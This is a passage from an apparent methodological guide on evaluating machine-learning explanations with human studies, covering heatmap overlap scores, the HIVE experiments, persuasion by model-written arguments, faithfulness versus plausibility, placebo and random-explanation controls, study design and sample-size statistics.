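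Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, avoided the cutoff. For each picture, ten people outlined the areas that best explained what the object was. The researchers combined the ten outlines into an attention mask, in which a pixel has more weight if more people chose it. On pictures of animals, people favoured the faces. For 100 pictures of cats and dogs, the researchers then calculated the average pixel-by-pixel difference between the heatmap and the mask. They also compared each heatmap with the plain outline of the animal, which gives every part of the animal equal weight.

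Another 200 people rated how well the heatmaps explained the object on a scale from 1 to 10. Their ratings correlated at .43 with the attention-mask scores and .27 with the outline scores. The mask scores are therefore closer to people's judgments, but they account for only about 18% of the variation in the ratings (.43²), so measuring overlap can't replace asking people about the explanation.

The reason may lie partly in the raters. Mohseni and colleagues found several biases:

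- Appearance. People rated LIME's blocky heatmaps lower than Grad-CAM's smooth ones, and overlap with the masks did not account for this.
- Missing parts. Ratings suffered more when a heatmap missed part of the animal than when it coloured the background.
- Leniency. No heatmap was rated below 3, although several had overlap scores below .3 out of 1.

Animal size complicates the evidence for the bias about missing parts, because the heatmaps that coloured a lot of background often came from pictures with a small animal. An experimenter could separate the effect of animal size from that of background colouring by widening and narrowing the coloured region on the same pictures. The leniency may not be a bias, because the heatmaps with very low scores showed several animals and coloured only one, and a person can sensibly think that one cat is enough reason to say "cat".

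Overlap scores are convenient because people mark the pictures only once, and researchers can reuse the marks for every new method. But the scores can be almost the same for an explanation of a right answer and an explanation of a wrong one. The supplementary material for *HIVE*, a study of image explanations, reports how often the hottest point of a Grad-CAM heatmap lay on the object. For everyday pictures that the model classified correctly, this happened 95% of the time when the heatmap explained the model's output, and 93% of the time when it explained the model's second choice, which was wrong.

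### Judging the output from its explanation

Kim, Meister and colleagues, in *HIVE*, ran the largest set of studies here, 19 of them with 50 people each. They tested four methods:

- Grad-CAM draws a heatmap for an existing model.
- BagNet is a model that adds up evidence from small patches of the picture, so its heatmap shows the actual sum.
- ProtoPNet compares parts of the picture with typical patches from its training pictures.
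- ProtoTree does the same in a series of yes-or-no steps.

All four classified birds by species, and Grad-CAM and BagNet also classified everyday pictures. The researchers hid the class names because a participant who sees a picture of a chair with the label "chair" doesn't need an explanation.

In the agreement task, participants saw one picture at a time with the explanation of the model's output, and said on a four-point scale how confident they were that the output was correct or incorrect. The model had got five of the ten pictures right and five wrong. In some versions of the study, people also saw three example pictures of the class the model had chosen. The table shows how often they believed the output, with the difference in percentage points:

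| Method and pictures | Believed correct outputs | Believed incorrect outputs | Difference | Difference with example pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 | 20.0 |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 | 28.0 |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 | – |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 | – |
| Grad-CAM, everyday | 70.8% | 55.2% | 15.6 | 22.0 |
| BagNet, everyday | 66.0% | 64.4% | 1.6 | 20.0 |

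Kim and colleagues stress that people believed about 60% of the incorrect outputs, and they attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as supporting what one has already been told. That may be right, but the participants may also have assumed that a computer is usually correct. These models were right on 67% to 82% of ordinary test pictures, so people had good reason to believe most outputs even if they learned nothing from the explanations. The study had no group without explanations, because people who see neither a label nor an explanation have nothing to judge. We therefore can't tell how much of the belief the explanations produced.

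#### The level of agreement and the difference

On birds, people believed correct outputs about equally often with three of the methods (72.4%, 75.6% and 73.2%), but people with Grad-CAM believed incorrect outputs almost as often as correct ones. A paper that reported only how often people believed correct outputs would make the three methods look equally good. With 50 people per study, a difference of 5 points or less could easily be chance.

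The same applies when an experimenter compares faithful explanations with unfaithful ones. Suppose there are 100 of each, and people agree with 80% of the faithful explanations and 75% of the unfaithful ones. Of the 155 explanations they agree with, 80 are faithful, which is 52%, compared with the 50% expected if they chose at random. If people agreed with only 60% of the faithful explanations and 15% of the unfaithful ones, 60 of the 75 explanations they agreed with would be faithful, which is 80%, even though they agreed less often.

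HIVE contrasts correct with incorrect outputs, which doesn't separate faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, because a heatmap can faithfully show why a model made a mistake. To compare faithful with unfaithful explanations, an experimenter first has to sort them, but tests of faithfulness can disagree about the same explanation, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) also points out. Using an invented classifier whose reasons are known, as Baer and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

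A large difference can also have the wrong cause. The example pictures raised the difference to between 20 and 28 points by letting people compare two birds and judge for themselves whether they belong to the same species, but the pictures don't explain what the model did.

#### Four explanations at once

In HIVE's distinction task, participants saw four explanations of the same picture, each for a different class, and were asked to choose the one for the correct class. This reduces confirmation bias, since the four competing claims can't all be right. Random guessing would give 25% accuracy.

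| Method and pictures | Model was right | Model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet, birds | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 54.5% | – |
| ProtoTree, birds | 33.8% | – |
| Grad-CAM, everyday | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| BagNet, everyday | 38.4% | 26.0% |

Grad-CAM on birds had nearly the worst result in the agreement task but the best in this one. Kim and colleagues suggest that explanations of correct outputs are more coherent and convincing. A simpler possibility is that people chose the strongest colours. In this task the four heatmaps shared one colour scale, so a class with more evidence looked redder. For BagNet, the reddest heatmap always belongs to the model's own choice. A person who always picks it would be right only when the model is right, and so would not be detecting the model's errors. People's scores were indeed much lower when the model was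 wrong.

The experimenters also had people judge single steps of an explanation. ProtoTree compares a patch of the picture with a patch from its training pictures and scores their similarity, and participants rated how similar the two patches looked. The correlation between their ratings and the model's scores was .06. When people disagree with an explanation, ratings of single steps can show which step they reject, which one overall rating can't do.

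Participants still wanted explanations. They said they would choose a model without explanations over one with them only if it were more accurate, by 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses such as naming birds and by 10.9 for high-risk uses such as driving. These are stated preferences from people who had just had trouble using the explanations to spot errors.

### Question order and persuasion

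None of these studies tested whether question order affects agreement, but it plausibly does. A person who has just said they agree with a suggestion may be reluctant to add that they don't understand it. Silva and colleagues showed their two statements together for every question, which could have raised the correlation between the answers. An experimenter can test for an order effect by asking half the participants about agreement first and the other half about understanding first, then comparing the two groups' answers.

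People who have already stated their own reasons may also judge an explanation by how well it matches those reasons. Participants who outlined a cat's face before rating heatmaps, for example, might prefer heatmaps that match their outline. It is safer to have different people give the reasons and rate the explanations, as Mohseni and colleagues did. Agreement might also fall once participants learn their scores, as their average rating of their own understanding did in HIVE, from 3.8 to 3.5 out of 5. Experimenters should therefore measure agreement before they reveal any results.

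Persuasion is harder to control, because the explanation may change people's idea of a good answer. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) measured this on 100 commonsense questions, half of them about social situations. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. People rated either the correct answer (in this case, "bedroom") or a wrong one from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). They saw GPT-4o's argument for that answer, its argument against it, or both. Ratings without an argument came from an earlier study. Five people rated each answer in each condition.

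| Argument shown | Social: correct answer | Social: wrong answer | Gap | General: correct answer | General: wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 2.34 | 1.77 | 4.35 | 2.41 | 1.94 |
| For | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 | 3.91 | 2.86 | 1.05 |
| Against | 2.72 | 1.85 | 0.87 | 3.28 | 1.96 | 1.32 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 | 3.70 | 2.24 | 1.46 |

Arguments in favour made wrong answers seem more plausible, as one would expect, but made correct answers seem less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest this is because people don't normally argue for the obvious, so an argument that "bedroom" is plausible makes it sound doubtful. The two effects cancelled out, so the average rating of all answers hardly changed. Someone who looked only at the average would have concluded that the arguments didn't persuade people, even though the gap between correct and wrong answers shrank by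 more than 40%.

The comparison with the earlier ratings is a little uncertain, since having any text to read might make people avoid the ends of the scale. Comparing arguments for and against avoids this problem, and the same answers were rated 0.6 to 1.1 points higher with an argument for them than with one against them. Palta and colleagues also report that answers with high initial ratings rose less or fell more, which they interpret as an anchoring effect. But a high initial average has less room to rise and is partly due to chance, so some of this pattern would appear without anchoring.

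Participants here rated the answers, not the arguments, but the result still matters for tests of agreement because a language model's explanation is often an argument for its answer. Reading the explanation may shift the standard a person then uses to judge whether its reasons are good. An experimenter can estimate the shift by having one group judge the answer without the explanation and another judge it after reading the explanation.

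### What agreement says about faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece by Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, argues that researchers should keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness altogether. Step by step, the argument is:

1. An explanation is faithful if it matches what drove the model's output.
2. People can't see what drove the output. If they understood the model, they wouldn't need the explanation.
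3. They therefore judge the explanation by their own idea of a good reason.
4. That idea does not depend on the model.
5. So agreement measures plausibility, and it is no evidence that the explanation is faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg leave step 4 mostly implicit. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) states it directly and applies it to overlap scores, which give a faithful explanation a lower score if the model's reasons were bad. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review, repeats a warning that some heatmaps resemble the output of an edge detector, software that traces outlines in a picture without using the model. People may see the outline of a bird and take it as the reason for the output "bird", even though the heatmap may depend very little on the model.

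The argument also applies to studies that measure how well people perform with an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, although the heatmap never shows what the model used.

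Step 2 is too strong as a general claim. People who have watched a model make many decisions, or who can change its input and rerun it, know something about what drives its outputs and can use that knowledge to judge an explanation. But most agreement studies show participants a single output with its explanation, and those participants usually lack that knowledge.

One objection to step 4 is that an accurate model probably uses many of the reasons that people use, so faithful explanations will often be plausible too, and agreement would be weak evidence of faithfulness. But this assumes that the model has good reasons, and the explanation was supposed to show whether it does. Suppose a model has good reasons for 90 of 100 decisions and bad reasons for 10, and people can tell good reasons from bad ones. They will agree with 90 explanations from a perfectly faithful method and with all 100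 from a text generator that always writes a sensible reason. Anyone who ranks the two by agreement will choose the generator, whose explanations hide the bad reasons behind the 10 decisions that most needed checking.

#### Reasons to measure it anyway

Agreement still has value. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, keeps plausibility among its goals because it helps people accept and interpret explanations. Explanations that ignore what readers expect can fail even when they are faithful. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* examines models in which one part selects words from a text and another part decides using only those words. The highlighted words are faithful in the sense that the second part saw nothing else. But the selection could carry a hidden signal, such as many highlights for "positive" and few for "negative". For one such model,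 the researchers trained a separate program to guess its verdicts on film reviews from only the positions of the highlights, and it was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This doesn't prove that the model used the positions. If it did, readers who agreed with the highlighted words would be agreeing with something that hadn't determined the verdict.

Disagreement can also expose a bad model. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) treats a faithful but implausible explanation as evidence of a problem with the model, which may have learned noise in its training data. As with the postcode rule, someone first has to establish by other means that the explanation is faithful. The model may also have found a real pattern that people don't know about, so an implausible reason is worth investigating but doesn't prove the model is wrong.

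Agreement matters most directly where people have to accept a decision or act on it. If radiologists reject fracture software's explanations, they may ignore the software even when it is right. But in Silva and colleagues' study, agreeing with a suggestion correlated only .41 with following it, and the kind of explanation made no significant difference to how often people followed the assistant. A hospital that wants to know whether its radiologists will use the software should therefore record what they do with its outputs, and use agreement ratings to find out why they ignore some of them.

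## Choosing the groups to compare

Suppose people read explanations of the bank's loan decisions and then correctly predict 78% of the model's decisions on changed applications. This score alone doesn't show that the explanations helped. People may already know whom banks tend to refuse, or they may have based their predictions on the original decision and ignored the reason given for it. They may also have tried harder because they had something to read. To separate these possibilities, the experimenter gives other participants the same task with something else in place of the explanation.

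| Group | What the group sees | What it controls for | What it means if the real explanation does no better |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | The application only | Prior knowledge and practice | The explanation added nothing to what people could already do |
| Output alone | "Refused" | Copying the output or reasoning from it | People used the decision, not the reason |
| Placebo explanation | "Refused because the application did not meet the model's criteria" | Having something explanatory to read | The content of the explanation made no difference |
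| Random or wrong explanation | "Refused because of her age", when age plays no role | Having attention drawn to any part of the input | It made no difference which part the explanation named |

The last column assumes a study large enough to detect a difference that matters.

Suppose people score 60% with no explanation, 78% with the real explanation, 65% with a placebo and 57% with a wrong explanation. The real explanation beats no explanation by 18 points, but the placebo achieves 5 of those, so only 13 come from the content. The real explanation beats the wrong one by 21 points, but 8 of those arise because the wrong explanation misled people into scoring below the placebo group. A large advantage over a wrong explanation is therefore weak evidence that the real one is good.

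Few studies can include every comparison group, so researchers should choose groups based on the claim they want to test. If a bank claims that applicants are better off with its explanations than with a bare refusal, it needs a group that sees the output alone. If it claims that the content of the explanations makes the difference, it needs a placebo group. Many papers use "no explanation" for people who saw the output without a reason, so readers may need to check which group the term refers to. In forward simulation, the output has to stay hidden to avoid label leakage.

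Sometimes an explanation repeats information that could be presented without it. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested written explanations of electricity forecasts, using language models instead of people to estimate how far off each forecast was. The models were right 35.8% of the time with the basic data, 39.2% with an explanation, feature scores and error statistics, and 41.7% with the scores and statistics but no explanation. Only the comparison between the last two groups isolates the effect of the explanation, and none of the differences was significant.

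The time participants spend with the material can also affect the results. *Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a chatbot that answers questions about heatmaps and similar explanations. The control group of 20 read material about the explanations instead of chatting. If they had just waited, any benefit of extra study would have looked like a benefit of conversation.

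### Placebo explanations

The placebo explanation comes from a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues. A researcher asked people at a library's copy machine to let her go first. When she had only five pages, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, and 94% agreed if she said she was in a rush. But 93% also agreed if she said "because I have to make copies", which doesn't explain why she should go first.

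Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same with a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty participants planned meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. A typical placebo asked for her age, weight and height "because the algorithm takes them into account". The real explanation said that the algorithm used them to calculate figures such as her minimum calorie intake. Each group had ten people:

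| | No explanation | Placebo | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Without the placebo group, this would have looked like strong evidence that real explanations create trust and a feeling of understanding. Eiband and colleagues therefore recommend a placebo as a baseline, though they present their results as tentative because the groups were small.

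However, their placebo wasn't quite empty, because it also promised that the recommended meal would give the best result. The four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so the promise, rather than the mere presence of a reason, may have persuaded them. To rule this out, the experimenter could show the promise to all three groups.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, used a placebo in a test of understanding. Their 189 participants chose the age at which people should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension, to get the largest total payout. In ten practice scenarios, everyone learned the best age after answering. One group of 63 learned nothing more. A second group also read a placebo explanation, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual". The third group read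 a real reason, such as that someone with a long lifespan should file later to get higher monthly payments. All participants then answered ten test scenarios without explanations.

| Group | Average error in practice (years) | Average error in the test (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Best age alone | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Placebo | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Real explanation | 2.95 | 2.52 |

Real explanations clearly beat the placebo (p = .0025), yet people were equally satisfied with the AI assistant in both groups. The advantage over the best age alone was smaller, 0.35 years instead of 0.53, and not quite significant (p = .073). It was significant when the researchers scored the same answers by the bonus they earned. Because the result depends on the scoring method, this comparison is less secure than the abstract suggests.

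Shymanski and colleagues also conclude that the placebo was equivalent to no explanation. Their test counted any difference under half a year as equivalent, but real explanations improved on no explanation by only 0.35 years. A placebo that made results 0.35 years worse could therefore still have counted as equivalent to no explanation.

A placebo group also matches the group with real explanations in ways that a group without explanations can't. In an earlier chess study by the same team, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), an assistant recommended moves during practice. The placebo explanation was "This move is the most advantageous", while a real one pointed out that the move attacked the king and a rook at once. Whenever a message appeared, the rest of the screen blurred. People with real explanations later solved test puzzles better than the placebo group, but not significantly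 better than people without explanations. The researchers suspect that the interruptions annoyed people. Comparing the real-explanation group with the placebo group is fairer because both had the same interruptions.

### Random and wrong explanations

A heatmap has no obvious placebo, because colouring any region implies that the region mattered. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes one solution, a control group that saw maps of whatever stands out in a picture, computed without the model. If real heatmaps do no better than these maps, people may benefit only because the heatmaps draw their eyes to something conspicuous.

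Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, ran a large experiment with random feature scores as the control. They tested three assumptions:

- Simple models are easier to interpret than complex ones.
- An explanation method that works with any model also works for any data, task or user.
- Any explanation is better than none.

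The 796 Mechanical Turk participants each made ten comparisons between two models that predicted the nightly price of Airbnb listings. They saw both models' predictions and errors for one listing, with bar charts of the most important features, and chose the model they expected to be more accurate on new listings. One model was trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. The researchers tested both on New York listings, so the New York model was the right answer.

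Each participant saw one of four kinds of chart. Ridge and lasso are simple linear models, and their charts showed their own weights. SHAP is a feature-attribution method that works with any model. The control charts showed random importances. The models used either 19 numerical features ("dense" data) or those and eight more, most of them categories such as room type ("sparse" data). That makes eight groups, with about 100 people in each. The table shows how often people chose the right model:

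| Data | Random charts | Ridge | Lasso | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 49.5% | 55.1% | 54.1% | 52.6% |
| Sparse | 60.2% | 46.7% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Both | 54.8% | 50.9% | 54.2% | 61.6% |

The random charts contained no information, so something else must explain the 60.2%. Dinu and colleagues suggest that people chose whichever model had the smaller error on the listing in front of them, despite a warning in the instructions. Choosing this way gives the right answer for 5 of the 10 dense listings and 6 of the 10 sparse ones, which almost exactly matches the random groups' scores.

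The other scores therefore look different when compared with the control group, which saw random charts, than when compared with guessing. On sparse data, SHAP scored nearly 20 points above guessing but only 9 points above random charts. Ridge scored close to guessing but 13.5 points below random charts, so its explanations may have discouraged people from using a shortcut that happened to work.

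Dinu and colleagues conclude that none of the assumptions holds in general. In their statistical model, ridge, the simplest method, did best with other factors held equal, but on sparse data it did worst and SHAP did best. The number of features in the chart, from 1 to 19, made no detectable difference. The evidence on the third assumption is indirect, because every group received an explanation.

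The comparison between methods is also weakened because each method came with its own pair of models. The two models' accuracy scores were .65 and .29 for SHAP on sparse data, but .448 and .440 for ridge on dense data. Some of SHAP's success may come from this wider gap, which would make the question easier. The gap can't be the whole reason, because it was also sizeable for ridge on sparse data (.61 and .46), where people did worst.

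A random explanation is the right control for testing whether a method picks out the right part of the input, but it isn't a neutral baseline. Dinu and colleagues call their random charts a placebo, even though these charts give people specific false information about which features matter. Shymanski and colleagues think that random or false explanations are generally unsuitable as a baseline. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them.

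### Separating the explanation from prior knowledge

A group without explanations shows how well people do with what they already know, but not how that knowledge changes the way they use an explanation. To study this effect, Chen and colleagues disguised the features for one group so that people couldn't rely on intuition.

Participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw the person's age and education, a prediction presented as a model's, and a highlight on the feature that supposedly decided the prediction. The researchers made up both the predictions and the highlights. The features had their real names for 136 participants and were called "feature A" and "feature B" for the other 106.

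Chen and colleagues assumed two intuitions about income, that education matters more than age and that more of either means more income. They expected people without usable intuitions to agree with the model more often, and people with intuitions to agree more when the prediction and highlight fitted those intuitions. Each participant judged eight people who were either young and highly educated or older with little education.

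The disguised group agreed with 70.6% of predictions and the other group with 54.3%, a clear difference. The next table covers only the 70 people in the group with real names who held both intuitions. The example is a young person with a master's degree:

| Prediction | Highlighted feature | Agreed with the model |
|---|---|---|
| High income | Education | 90.7% |
| High income | Age | 83.6% |
| Low income | Age | 25.0% |
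| Low income | Education | 22.1% |

Only the two rows with the same prediction show the effect of the explanation alone. Between them, highlighting education instead of age raised agreement by 7 points, or ten more answers out of 140. Agreement dropped much more in the other rows, mostly because of the prediction, since people who expect a high income will reject "low income" whichever feature is highlighted. Chen and colleagues also make this point.

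The study's conclusion that people rely too much on a model when they lack intuition is weaker than it looks. Half of the predictions were designed to contradict the assumed intuitions, which kept agreement low in the group with real names. When a prediction fitted their intuitions, the 70 people in that group agreed with it about 87% of the time, more than the disguised group did overall. If the model's predictions had fitted intuition more often, the difference between the groups might have been reversed. Also, only the group with real names answered questions about its intuitions beforehand, which may have made people readier to apply them.

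The experiment still shows that the same highlight can have a different effect depending on what people believe. This is a problem for studies with familiar pictures and texts, because people already know what a cat looks like and which words make a review negative, so their answers combine the explanation with their own knowledge. Experimenters can't rename the features of a photograph, but they can use unfamiliar categories or artificial material, such as Baer and colleagues' line charts, which had no labels on their axes. They can also ask people beforehand what they expect to matter. Only 70 of 136 people held both of Chen and colleagues' assumptions, even though these seemed safe.

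Disguising features stops participants from using the intuitions that real users rely on. A radiologist checking an X-ray for fractures can reject a heatmap that highlights the label in the corner, because she knows the label isn't part of the bone. If the study replaces the X-ray with "region A" and "region B", she can't do this, and the study can no longer show whether explanations help her catch errors.

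An experimenter with enough participants for four groups can test named and disguised features, each with and without explanations. Suppose explanations raise simulation accuracy from 50% to 68% with disguised features but only from 66% to 70% with named ones. The explanations evidently contain information about the model, but people gain little from it when they can use what they know about the subject, either because they had already guessed the rule or because they trust their own ideas more than the explanations.

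### One condition per participant, or all of them

In a between-participants design, each person sees only one condition, such as the placebo, while in a within-participants design, each person sees all of them. A within-participants design needs fewer people, because comparing each person's results across conditions largely cancels out differences in ability.

The drawback is that people can't forget what an explanation taught them. Suppose they correctly predict 60% of the bank's decisions without explanations and 75% with them. Half the participants start without explanations and improve from 60% to 75% when they receive them. The other half start with explanations, score 75%, learn the postcode rule, and still score 74% without them. The averages are 75% with explanations and 67% without, so the measured gain is 8 points instead of the true 15. This error remains even though the order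 varies. Comparing only the first halves would remove it, but that is a between-participants design.

Trust also carries over between conditions, because people adjust it to how well a system has performed so far. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) gave each participant one condition for this reason. Participants who see several conditions can also guess the hypothesis. Someone who reads "Refused", then a placebo, then a detailed reason will know which one the researcher hopes participants will rate highest.

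Giving each person only one condition is therefore safer for tests of learning and trust. Showing everyone all conditions suits quick judgements that teach people little, such as whether a heatmap covers the right part of a picture. It also suits studies of experts, who are hard to recruit. A study can also mix the two designs. In *CoAX* (2026), each of 335 people saw only one type of explanation, so that learning from one type couldn't affect the results for another. But everyone who got explanations predicted the model's output both with and without them on the screen.

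A within-participants design has to account for the order of conditions, since people improve with practice and later get tired. A computer can shuffle the order for each person, but with few conditions it's better to balance the orders deliberately. Four conditions have 24 possible orders, of which four are enough if equal numbers of people get each: ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. Across these four orders, every condition appears once in each position and comes directly after every other condition once.

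The cases should also rotate, so that each application appears in every condition across the study but no participant sees the same one twice. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), which studied distorted pictures rather than explanations, followed this rule for its distorted versions so that people couldn't recognise a picture from memory.

### Lay people or experts

The participants should resemble the people in the claim:

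| Claim | Participants |
|---|---|
| Applicants understand why the bank refused them | People who might apply for a loan |
| Loan officers catch more of the model's errors | Loan officers |
| Developers find flaws in the model | Developers who work with such models |
| Short rules are easier to apply than long ones | Lay people, on an invented task |

Expertise in a subject is separate from expertise in AI, so a radiologist may know nothing about machine learning. Students are a poor substitute for radiologists in a study of fracture heatmaps because they lack the knowledge to reject a bad one. All of Eiband and colleagues' participants had a background in IT, so their reaction to "the algorithm" may not be typical of people who use nutrition apps. Shymanski and colleagues limit their conclusions about satisfaction to people who know neither the subject nor machine learning, because some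 evidence suggests that experts' ratings are more informative.

Screening narrows the population further. *CoAX* excluded 165 of its 500 participants because they failed questions about how to read its explanations, so its results apply to people who can already read them. Screening should happen before people are assigned to groups, as it did in Baer and colleagues' study. If people drop out after that because they can't follow a difficult explanation, only the more capable ones remain in that group, and the explanation looks better than it is.

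Experimenters should also test participants' expertise rather than ask about it. In the chess study, participants described themselves as beginners, intermediates or experts, but there was no evidence that these descriptions matched how well they played.

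## Sample size and statistical analysis

After choosing the groups, the experimenter has to decide how many people each one needs. With too few, an explanation that really helps can look useless. For two groups of equal size, the usual formula is:

people per group = 2 × (z for the error rate + z for power)² × variance / difference²

The error rate is the chance of finding a difference when none exists, and power is the chance of detecting a real one. Each corresponds to a point on the normal curve, called z, which is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% test and 0.842 for 80% power. The variance is the squared standard deviation of people's scores. The difference is the smallest one the study should be able to detect.

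Baer and colleagues planned their heatmap study this way. They assumed that people's accuracy would spread evenly between .35 and .95, which gives a standard deviation of .60/√12 = .173. For a difference of .086, the formula gives:

2 × (1.645 + 0.842)² × .173² / .086² ≈ 50

Other choices would have needed more people:

| Change to the plan | People per group |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| Two-sided test | 64 |
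| 90% power | 70 |
| Half the difference (.043) | about 200 |
| Standard deviations of .237 and .179 | 74 |

The last row uses the standard deviations that Baer and colleagues observed in the 100% and 85% groups. With 50 people per group, these raise the detectable difference from .086 to about .104. If the true drop was .086, the study had only about a two in three chance of detecting it, which helps explain why this comparison was inconclusive.

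The researchers had called their estimate of how much scores would vary conservative, and it was almost exactly right on average across the four groups (.174). But scores varied little among people with poor heatmaps, nearly all of whom scored close to chance, and varied more among those with good heatmaps, because only some of them learned the rule. The estimate was therefore too low for the comparison where the study most needed precision.

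If every participant sees both conditions, the formula uses how much the difference between a person's two scores varies across participants. If the two scores correlate at .6, the original plan needs about 20 people in total instead of 100. This design only works if what people learn in one condition doesn't carry over to the other.

Reiter (2017), who evaluates text-generation systems, points out that researchers often have no idea how big an effect to expect, and suggests that 50 subjects is often a good number to aim for. With 50 people per group, a one-sided test with 80% power can detect a difference of half a standard deviation. If the 50 people are split into two groups, it can detect only differences of at least 0.7 standard deviations.

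It is better to enter the smallest difference that would matter in practice. If a bank would only pay for explanations that raise simulation accuracy by at least ten points, the difference to enter is ten points. A pilot study can help estimate the standard deviation, but not the difference. With ten people per group and a standard deviation of .173, the estimated difference could be off by about .16 in either direction.

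### When a difference is not significant

"No significant difference" can mean that there is no difference, or that the study was too small to detect one. The comparison between 85% and 100% overlap gave p = .059, just above the usual threshold of .05, which doesn't show that the two kinds of heatmap are equally useful.

To support a claim like that, researchers can use a non-inferiority test. They first set a margin, the smallest drop that they would care about. The test then assumes that the true drop is at least that large and checks whether the data contradict this. Baer and colleagues set the margin at .10, or two more errors in 20 charts. The test statistic is:

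t = (margin − observed drop) / standard error

Accuracy fell by .019 from 70% to 55% overlap, so t = (.100 − .019)/.026 ≈ 3.1, which is well above the required value of about 1.66 and makes a drop of .10 implausible. Accuracy fell by .066 from 100% to 85% overlap, so t = (.100 − .066)/.042 ≈ 0.8, which is below the required value, and a drop of .10 remains possible.

Together with the ordinary test for a drop, this gives four possible verdicts:

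| Verdict | Significant drop? | Drop of .10 ruled out? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful reduction | Yes | No | 100% to 70% |
| Small but detectable | Yes | Yes | None in this study |
| No meaningful difference | No | Yes | 70% to 55% |
| Inconclusive | No | No | 100% to 85% |

The label "meaningful reduction" is too strong, because it covers any drop that might be .10 or more, even if the drop hasn't been shown to be that large. The step from 85% to 70% got this label with an estimated drop of .081, which is below the .10 margin. Showing that a drop exceeds .10 requires running the test in the other direction. Based on the published figures, only the drop from 100% to 55% would pass that test (p ≈ .044).

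Researchers also have to set the margin before anyone sees the data. With a margin of .20, the inconclusive comparison would have counted as "no meaningful difference".

### Many answers from one person

A study with 100 people and 20 test items collects 2,000 answers, but these aren't 2,000 separate pieces of evidence. Someone who has worked out the bank's postcode rule will get nearly every item right, so the twentieth answer adds little to the first nineteen. The within-person correlation measures how much more alike two answers from one person are than two answers from different people. If it is .2, the amount of independent information is:

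2,000 / (1 + (20 − 1) × .2) = 2,000 / 4.8 ≈ 417 answers

With an effective sample size of 417 and an accuracy of about 50%, the margin of error is 4.8 percentage points either way. Treating all the answers as independent would give a margin of 2.2 points. Recruiting more people helps much more than adding items. Giving each person 40 items raises the effective sample size to about 455, while recruiting 200 people raises it to 833.

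The simplest solution is to calculate one score per person and compare the scores, as Baer and colleagues did. This accounts for variation between people but not between items, which are also a sample. In the study of reasoning texts by Levy and colleagues, 80 people answered the same 50 questions. Their scores had a standard deviation of 8.6 points, so the average of 29.0% has a margin of error of about 1.9 points and is clearly above the 25% expected from guessing. But this holds only for those 50 questions. If the difficulty of such questions varies with a standard deviation of 20 points, a different set of 50 could easily have shifted the average by five points, so even "slightly better than chance" is uncertain. Reducing this uncertainty would have required more questions rather than more participants.

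A mixed-effects model handles people and items together. For right-or-wrong answers, it looks like this:

log-odds of a correct answer = baseline + effect of the explanation + person + item

The log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance of a correct answer. They are 0 when p is 50% and have no upper or lower limit, so effects can be added together. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the explanation adds 0.8. An average participant then has a 69% chance of answering an average item correctly. A strong participant (+1) has an 86% chance on an average item and a 57% chance on a hard one (−1.5).

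The terms for person and item are called random effects because the model treats people and items as random draws from larger populations and estimates how much each varies. Four or five items are too few to estimate the variation between items well. If the explanation may help more on some items than on others, the model should also let the explanation's effect vary between items.

Narayanan and colleagues described plain regressions with no random effects for participants or questions. Leaving these out doesn't always make a result look too certain. Every participant in the length experiment saw every length, so slow readers were slow at all of them, and leaving out the participant effects mostly added noise. Leaving out the question effects was more likely to make the results look too certain, because there were only two questions for each combination of lines and terms.

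### Learners and guessers

The experimenter may also want to know whether a particular person has learned anything. Someone guessing on 20 two-way choices gets at least 14 right 5.8% of the time and at least 15 right 2.1% of the time, so 15 is the lowest score that beats chance at the 5% level. For Levy and colleagues' 50 four-way questions, the lowest such score is 19.

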